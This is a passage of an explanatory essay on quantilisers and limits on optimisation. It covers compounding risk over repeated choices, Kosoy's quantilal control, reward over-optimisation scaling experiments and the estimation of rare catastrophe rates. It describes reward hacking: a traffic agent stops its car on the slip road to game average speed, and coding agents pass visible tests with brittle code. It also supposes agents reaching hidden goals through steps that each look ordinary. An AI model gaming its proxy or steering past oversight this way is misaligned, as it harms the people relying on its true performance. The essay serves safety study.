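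An exemption makes more sense if the limit applies to outcomes, as in the earlier example of a cure with a one in 10,000 chance of arriving anyway. The designers could let the agent raise that chance by any amount, but not make any other outcome more than 100 times as likely as before. However, if the cure saved millions of lives, the resulting changes to pensions, housing and elections would also have had about a one in 10,000 chance beforehand. Unless the designers exempted these changes too, the agent could never raise the chance of the cure above 1%, but each exemption would also remove a limit on some harm.

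*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) explores a similar idea for agents that must leave the world nearly unchanged. One of its definitions of low impact describes the universe by a huge number of well-chosen variables and requires the agent to have little effect on their values. The designers then add loopholes that allow one specific large effect. There is reason for optimism because people often have a much clearer idea of the good they want than of all the harm they want to avoid. This seems true of a cure for a disease, but less true of the cure's consequences.

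### Many choices in a row

A quantiliser can reach a very unusual outcome without a tiny q. Taylor's example has two separate games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 0.125.

If the agent quantilises each game separately, it always names two numbers above 0.875. If it quantilises the pair, it picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the base distribution causes it one time in 64, the agent that quantilises the pair one time in eight, and the agent that quantilises each game every time. The expected harm is therefore eight times the base distribution's when the agent quantilises the pair, and 64 times when it quantilises each game. Quantilising each game does score higher, with an average total of 1.875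 compared with about 1.67 for the pair.

As with the grid agent's daily changes, the factor can reach (1/q)^n over n choices, so ten choices at q = 0.1 allow a factor of 10^10. To hold the overall factor to 100 over ten choices, the designers have to raise q to about 0.63, so that the agent discards only the worst 37% of its options at each choice.

The next table gives an illustrative calculation of how much that caution lowers the agent's score. Each choice's score is an independent standard normal variable, the agent ranks perfectly, and the overall density ratio is at most 100 in every row.

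| Number of choices | Cutoff for each choice | Average total score, each choice quantilised | Average total score, whole sequence quantilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 9.9 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 13 | 84 |

Choosing among whole sequences scores higher for the same limit, by a factor of more than six with 1,000 choices. But the agent has to rank entire courses of action in advance, including how it would respond to whatever happens. p is also larger for a whole sequence. If a person has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, p for a sequence of 10,000 days is about 1%, and a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 has no useful guarantee over that period.

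#### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor's most extreme case is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with both equally likely under the base distribution. For some reason, a computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Certain sequences of trades would produce the code of a hostile superintelligence.

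No single trade is suspicious, because a human trader would make each one half the time. Each trade therefore has a density ratio of at most 2, but the ratio for a sequence of a million trades can be 2^1,000,000, a number with about 300,000 digits.

With two equally likely options and a cutoff of 0.5, a quantiliser takes the option it ranks higher. It therefore maximises on every trade, and what it does over a million minutes depends entirely on how it ranks trades. If it ranks them by expected profit, the file will contain gibberish. Taylor accepts that quantilising each trade separately wouldn't produce the hostile program here, and thinks that this approach usually isn't dangerous. But an agent that ranks each trade by its consequences in two years' time, when the program could be earning money for it, might have a reason to write the program.

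#### Harms that add up

Quantilising each choice separately would be acceptable if the total cost were always the sum of the costs of individual choices, which Taylor calls an additive cost constraint. Each choice would then have an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's, so the expected total would also be at most 1/q times the base distribution's total, however many games there are. This is why the grid agent's risk from single harmful changes came to only about 1% after 100 days.

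The share-trading example shows how badly the assumption of additive costs can fail, because all of the cost comes from how the trades combine. The assumption can also fail in more ordinary cases. Suppose one change in 1,000 to the grid software silences an alarm and one in 1,000 raises the load limit, and that the grid collapses only if the alarm is silenced on Monday and the limit is raised on Tuesday. Engineers would cause a collapse once in a million times. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 can make each change up to 10% of the time, so it can cause a collapse 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the engineers. Someone who assumed additive costs would have expected a factor of 100.

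Taylor asked for an assumption in between, strict enough to forbid the encoded program but loose enough to permit ordinary repeated choices.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version of quantilising for long sequences of actions in 2018. She used a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. In this model, the world is always in one of finitely many states, each with a reward, and each action moves it to a new state with known probabilities. An action therefore affects which states the agent can reach later.

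Each state carries a hidden penalty. The agent knows only that a trusted reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, would incur an average penalty of at most η. It picks the policy with the best guaranteed result, meaning the policy's average reward minus the largest average penalty consistent with that limit. Both averages can give less weight to the distant future.

Kosoy proves that the worst penalty has a simple form. Compare how much of its time the agent spends in each state with how much the reference policy spends there, and let M be the largest of these ratios. An adversary who wanted to hurt the agent would put the entire penalty in the state with that ratio, so the guarantee is

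average reward − η × M.

M is the quantiliser's density ratio, applied to time spent in states. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on situations makes a similar comparison.

Suppose the engineers run a grid in a basic mode 90% of the time, in an improved mode 9% of the time and in a finely tuned mode 1% of the time, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The agent can stay in any mode. Copying the engineers gives an average reward of 0.11 with an M of 1. Spending 90% of the time in the improved mode and 10% in the tuned mode gives 1.1 with an M of 10, and staying in the tuned mode gives 2 with an M of 100. If η is 0.001, these three policies guarantee average rewards of 0.109, 1.09 and 1.9, so the agent stays in the tuned mode. If η is 0.02, they guarantee 0.09, 0.9 and 0, so the agent mixes the improved and tuned modes.

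The ratio doesn't compound over time. An agent with an M of 10 that runs the grid for thirty years incurs at most ten times the penalty the engineers would have incurred in that time. If η is at least the average amount by which the proxy reward overrates the true reward under the reference policy, the guaranteed result is also a lower limit on the agent's average true reward.

The best policy of this type, which Kosoy calls quantilal, can always choose actions based only on the current state and the time. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the policy needs only the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

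Kosoy also gives an algorithm for finding the best policy. It first uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the best guarantee. Then, for each action in each state in turn, it finds how high it can set that action's minimum probability without lowering the guarantee. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilising in this setting is not fundamentally harder than maximising. The first version could approximate the best policy to any desired accuracy, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) showed that an algorithm can find it exactly, still in polynomial time.

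All of this assumes that harm can be assigned to individual states. This is Taylor's additive assumption, made more flexible because the designers decide what a state includes. In the share-trading example, they could include the whole file so far. A particular million-bit file has a probability of 2^-1,000,000 under the reference policy, so even an agent with an M of 100 would essentially never write it. But there would then be more than 2^1,000,000 states, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would never finish. If the designers leave the file out, the calculation is easy but misses the danger.

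The agent must also know the probability of every transition, which is unrealistic outside small models. Kosoy hoped to extend the method to agents that learn about their environment as they act, including when it contains traps they can never leave. That would require a reference policy with only a small chance of falling into a trap.

### Steering through ordinary steps

A capable agent could reach a distant goal through steps that each look normal. Suppose that when people are in charge, the amount of authority a company gives its AI system changes each day by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution. After 100 days, it will typically be within ten or twenty units of where it started. An agent that always chooses from the top 10% of changes will have raised it by about 175 units. With people in charge, an increase that large would happen less than once in 10^68 periods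 of 100 days, even though they take steps like each of the agent's on about one day in ten.

Kosoy later defended a design that quantilises over short intervals. The base distribution is what the user would do, and the score is the user's estimate, at the end of the interval, of the chance of eventual success. In chess, the AI would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach. It would repeat this throughout the game and play far better than the user, but not as well as an unrestricted chess program.

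A critic answered that a much smarter agent could still achieve its goal. Suppose the agent considers it overwhelmingly valuable to turn off the stars and save their energy until the universe is colder. If it were forbidden to do anything that people find frightening, it would look for ways to turn off the stars without frightening them. Quantilising wouldn't help much if the agent judged every small action by how well it served that goal. The critic thought this was why the safety bound gets so much worse when an agent quantilises repeatedly.

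Kosoy replied that in each interval the AI optimises only for what the user will think at the end of that interval. It never sets a long-term goal and then finds a path to it that stays close to normal behaviour at every step. If the probability that the user would turn off the stars is far below the cutoff q, the AI is unlikely to do so either. The critic accepted the correction but remarked that this relies heavily on the user's estimates.

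The risk from a long sequence of actions depends on whether the user's mistakes cancel out. Suppose that over each interval the user's estimate has a correlation of only 0.1 with some hidden harm, and that the AI always picks from the top 10%. After 100 intervals, the harm has drifted by about 1.8 times its normal spread under human control, which people might not notice. After 10,000 intervals, it has drifted by about 18 times that spread. Chess suggests that such a correlation is realistic. The critic noted that computers are so much better than people at chess that many of the moves both rate highly may be ones that people misjudge. In chess, these misjudged moves help the user, because the computer's goal is also to win.

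## Experiments, and how small a tail can be measured

The most direct test of quantilisers, Carey (2019), used recordings of people playing three simple games. It compared average performance and could not have detected a rare catastrophe. Later experiments on other optimisers have the same limitation, so estimating p requires different methods.

### Quantilisers in three games

Carey altered each game so that an agent could get a high proxy score while playing badly.

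| Game | Human attempts | Proxy score | True performance | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

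To make a quantiliser, Carey ranked the human attempts by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The smallest q was 0.01. Carey also trained an imitator on all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent to maximise the proxy score.

The quantilisers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantiliser with a q of 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, but those with a larger q did not. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

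The theory would not lead us to expect this. Carey's guarantee for quantilisers applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden effects can only be harmful. But the guarantee sets a minimum for the worst case, which doesn't imply an improvement on imitation. In practice, selection helps if the attempts with high proxy scores are also good attempts. This was true in Hopper because players whose robot leaned further forward also tended to perform better.

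The network's imitation is imperfect, and Carey notes that the agent also learns from a sample of attempts instead of the base distribution itself. The top 1% of attempts is only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not consistently raise the proxy score, so the network probably failed to reproduce whatever made the selected games score well.

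The Hopper agent also took actions that its human demonstrators couldn't. Players could only push each joint with full force in either direction or leave it alone, but the agent applied the average of the pushes that the network predicted, so it could use partial force. The p/q bound doesn't cover these actions because they are outside the base distribution.

### Stronger selection with the same proxy

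There is much more evidence about best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised a language model's answers against one of these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score under best-of-n was close to

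d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gold score peaked at n = 30, best-of-n would be no better than a single random answer by n = 46,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000, where best-of-n has the same limit on its density ratio as a quantiliser with a q of about 0.000017.

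Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve but used much more KL divergence to get the same effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the best-of-n experiment with newer models and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They tested proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, raising n to 8,192 while holding each proxy fixed. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

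They also prove a limit of this form for normally distributed rewards. If K is the KL divergence and a is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2aM)))

standard deviations. With a = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from about 3.8 to 5.2. The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula, since a plain logarithm fits almost as well.

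Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of aM. A quantiliser's KL divergence is ln(1/q), so ten times as much data would justify a cutoff q about ten times smaller. This is sensible for average reward, but more preference data does not lower p, so the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, p/q, would rise about tenfold.

Longer training can also cause over-optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that a smaller AI judge would prefer, and rated them with a separate judge of 32 billion parameters. With one trained judge that reasons before giving its verdict, the writer's Elo rating (based on head-to-head wins, as in chess) peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge peaked lower but ended higher, at 542.

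On human-written stories, judges that reason also agreed with the large judge more often than judges that answer immediately did. But the judges that answer immediately produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons. The two types of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a designer can't assume the proxy that is most accurate on ordinary plans will be the best one to optimise.

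### More capable agents with the same proxy

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters while holding the proxy fixed. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. They suggest that a larger model may be better at modelling its human demonstrators. They tested only two sizes and warn that the pattern may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

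In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found more worrying results with reinforcement learning agents. They wrote nine flawed proxies for an Atari game and for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, then trained neural networks of increasing size on each. For five of the proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it fell suddenly.

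In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that is joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the slip road, which keeps the motorway traffic flowing freely, but the stopped car's passengers never arrive. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

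Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The results depended on which factor they changed. In the Atari game, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward did not fall as the network grew, but it eventually fell with longer training.

They tried to detect bad agents by measuring how much an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted agent. Each of the three detectors did well on some tasks, but on at least one task it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

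More recent results on capability are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions, with another language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. During training on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

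In the medical test with the weak checker, the error rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7 billion, 14 billion or 32 billion parameters. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result that larger models don't exploit a fixed proxy more than smaller ones do.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents on tests they can see and tests they can't. Nearly all the agents do very well on the visible tests, but stronger agents have a smaller gap between their visible and hidden test scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less exploitation by larger models, although the lowest rate, at 32 billion parameters, was still 11.9%. But in the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, and the rate rose from 0.48 at 7 billion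 parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion.

These results are compatible if the effect of capability depends on whether it is harder to do the job properly or to exploit the proxy. A weak coding agent may pass the visible tests with brittle code because it can't write a sound program, whereas a stronger agent can, so its gap is smaller. By contrast, only the larger networks found the strategy of stopping the car on the slip road. *SpecBench* is weaker evidence about capability than the experiments of Pan and Mahmoud, because its agents differ in much more than size.

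These experiments measure average quality or the frequency of common faults, often as judged by another AI model, and none measures the probability of catastrophe. Designers can use the results to estimate roughly when more optimisation stops being useful, but they can learn almost nothing about p, because a sample of 1,000 answers would miss a one in 10,000 catastrophe about 90% of the time. Average quality could keep improving while the agent's risk of catastrophe rose from one in a million to one in 10,000.

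### Counting clean draws

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw plans from the base distribution, have the agent carry them out in a safe simulation, and count the catastrophes. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

After N clean draws, designers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. To show that a quantiliser's risk is at most 0.1%, they must show that p is at most 0.001 × q.

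| Cutoff q | Clean draws needed for a risk of at most 0.1% | Clean draws needed for a risk of at most one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 300 million |
| 0.001 | 3 million | 3 billion |
| 0.0001 | 30 million | 30 billion |

If someone had checked all of Carey's Hopper attempts and found no catastrophe, the upper limit on risk at q = 0.01 would still be about 8%. For the 380 games of Video Pinball, it would be 79%.

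One catastrophe among the draws raises the limit to about 4.7/N, so the designers would need about 470,000 draws instead of 300,000. If reviewers notice only half of all catastrophes, finding none gives a limit of 6/N. If they can't recognise a certain kind of catastrophe, they won't find it however many draws they review.

Designers could instead test the quantiliser's own choices. Then 3,000 clean choices are enough to show that its risk is at most 0.1%. With a q of 0.01, the agent still has to draw about 300,000 plans to make those choices, but people review only 3,000. Unlike a test of the base distribution, however, this test covers only that agent's ranking, and better ranking alone can raise the risk nearly fortyfold, as in the earlier example.

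Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed when the base distribution is a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers from an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common. They weight each answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 10% in the unsafe version and 0.01% in the tested one counts as one thousandth of an answer each time it is drawn.

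With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. About 95% of the time, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same idea with agents in mind. An agent's rare failures might include deleting a company's database.

Estimating p by importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both models, which designers can calculate for an imitator but not for the people it imitates. The method can also miss kinds of catastrophe that the unsafe version rarely produces, and the estimate will then probably be too low.

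Such estimates are also hard to evaluate. An estimate of zero looks almost perfect if the true probability is one in a million, but it would make the p/q bound zero at every cutoff. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Forecasting events rarer than the sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that haven't yet occurred in testing. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of doing so. They measure this "elicitation probability" for each test prompt, and use the highest values to predict the maximum among a much larger number of prompts.

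1. Measure the elicitation probability P of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises as P rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

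For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the straight line holds, it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

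The method is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample are distributed. Under fairly general conditions, this distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. These errors were mostly in forecasts of very small probabilities, which are the ones that matter for p.

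The forecasts were better at predicting what fraction of prompts would produce the behaviour regularly, and were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was typically off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 on the same task. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the main method's predictions of this fraction were typically off by a factor of about 11.

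Any error in p carries over to the p/q bound, so if designers underestimate p tenfold, they also underestimate the ceiling tenfold.

The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about three orders of magnitude larger than their test sets. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to 300,000 is within that range, but forecasting to 30 million is not. They expect forecasts beyond that range to work too, but haven't tested them. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten highest scores, which change from one sample to the next, and a small test set may contain nothing from the true tail.

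### Estimates for a stronger agent

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they keep the language model the same. They extrapolate to more uses of the same agent, not to a stronger agent.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the probability varies substantially both between models and between sets of prompts. An estimate for one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. This doesn't show that stronger models are riskier, because the models also differ in many other ways.

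An old estimate of p still applies if the new agent only ranks plans better or uses a smaller q, although a smaller q requires a more precise estimate. Designers need new tests if the source of plans or the agent's skill at carrying them out has changed.

Fitting a trend across several weaker agents might help, but the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found show how this could fail. An agent that can't yet carry out a catastrophic plan will cause no catastrophes in tests, however many times designers run them, and neither will the weaker agents before it, so the first sign of a change could be a catastrophe.

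Longer action sequences also make testing slower. If harm can come from a combination of choices over 100 days, each draw has to be a whole 100-day sequence. With a q of 0.01 for the whole sequence, showing that the risk is at most 0.1% would take 300,000 sequences without harm, or about 82,000 years of simulated operation.
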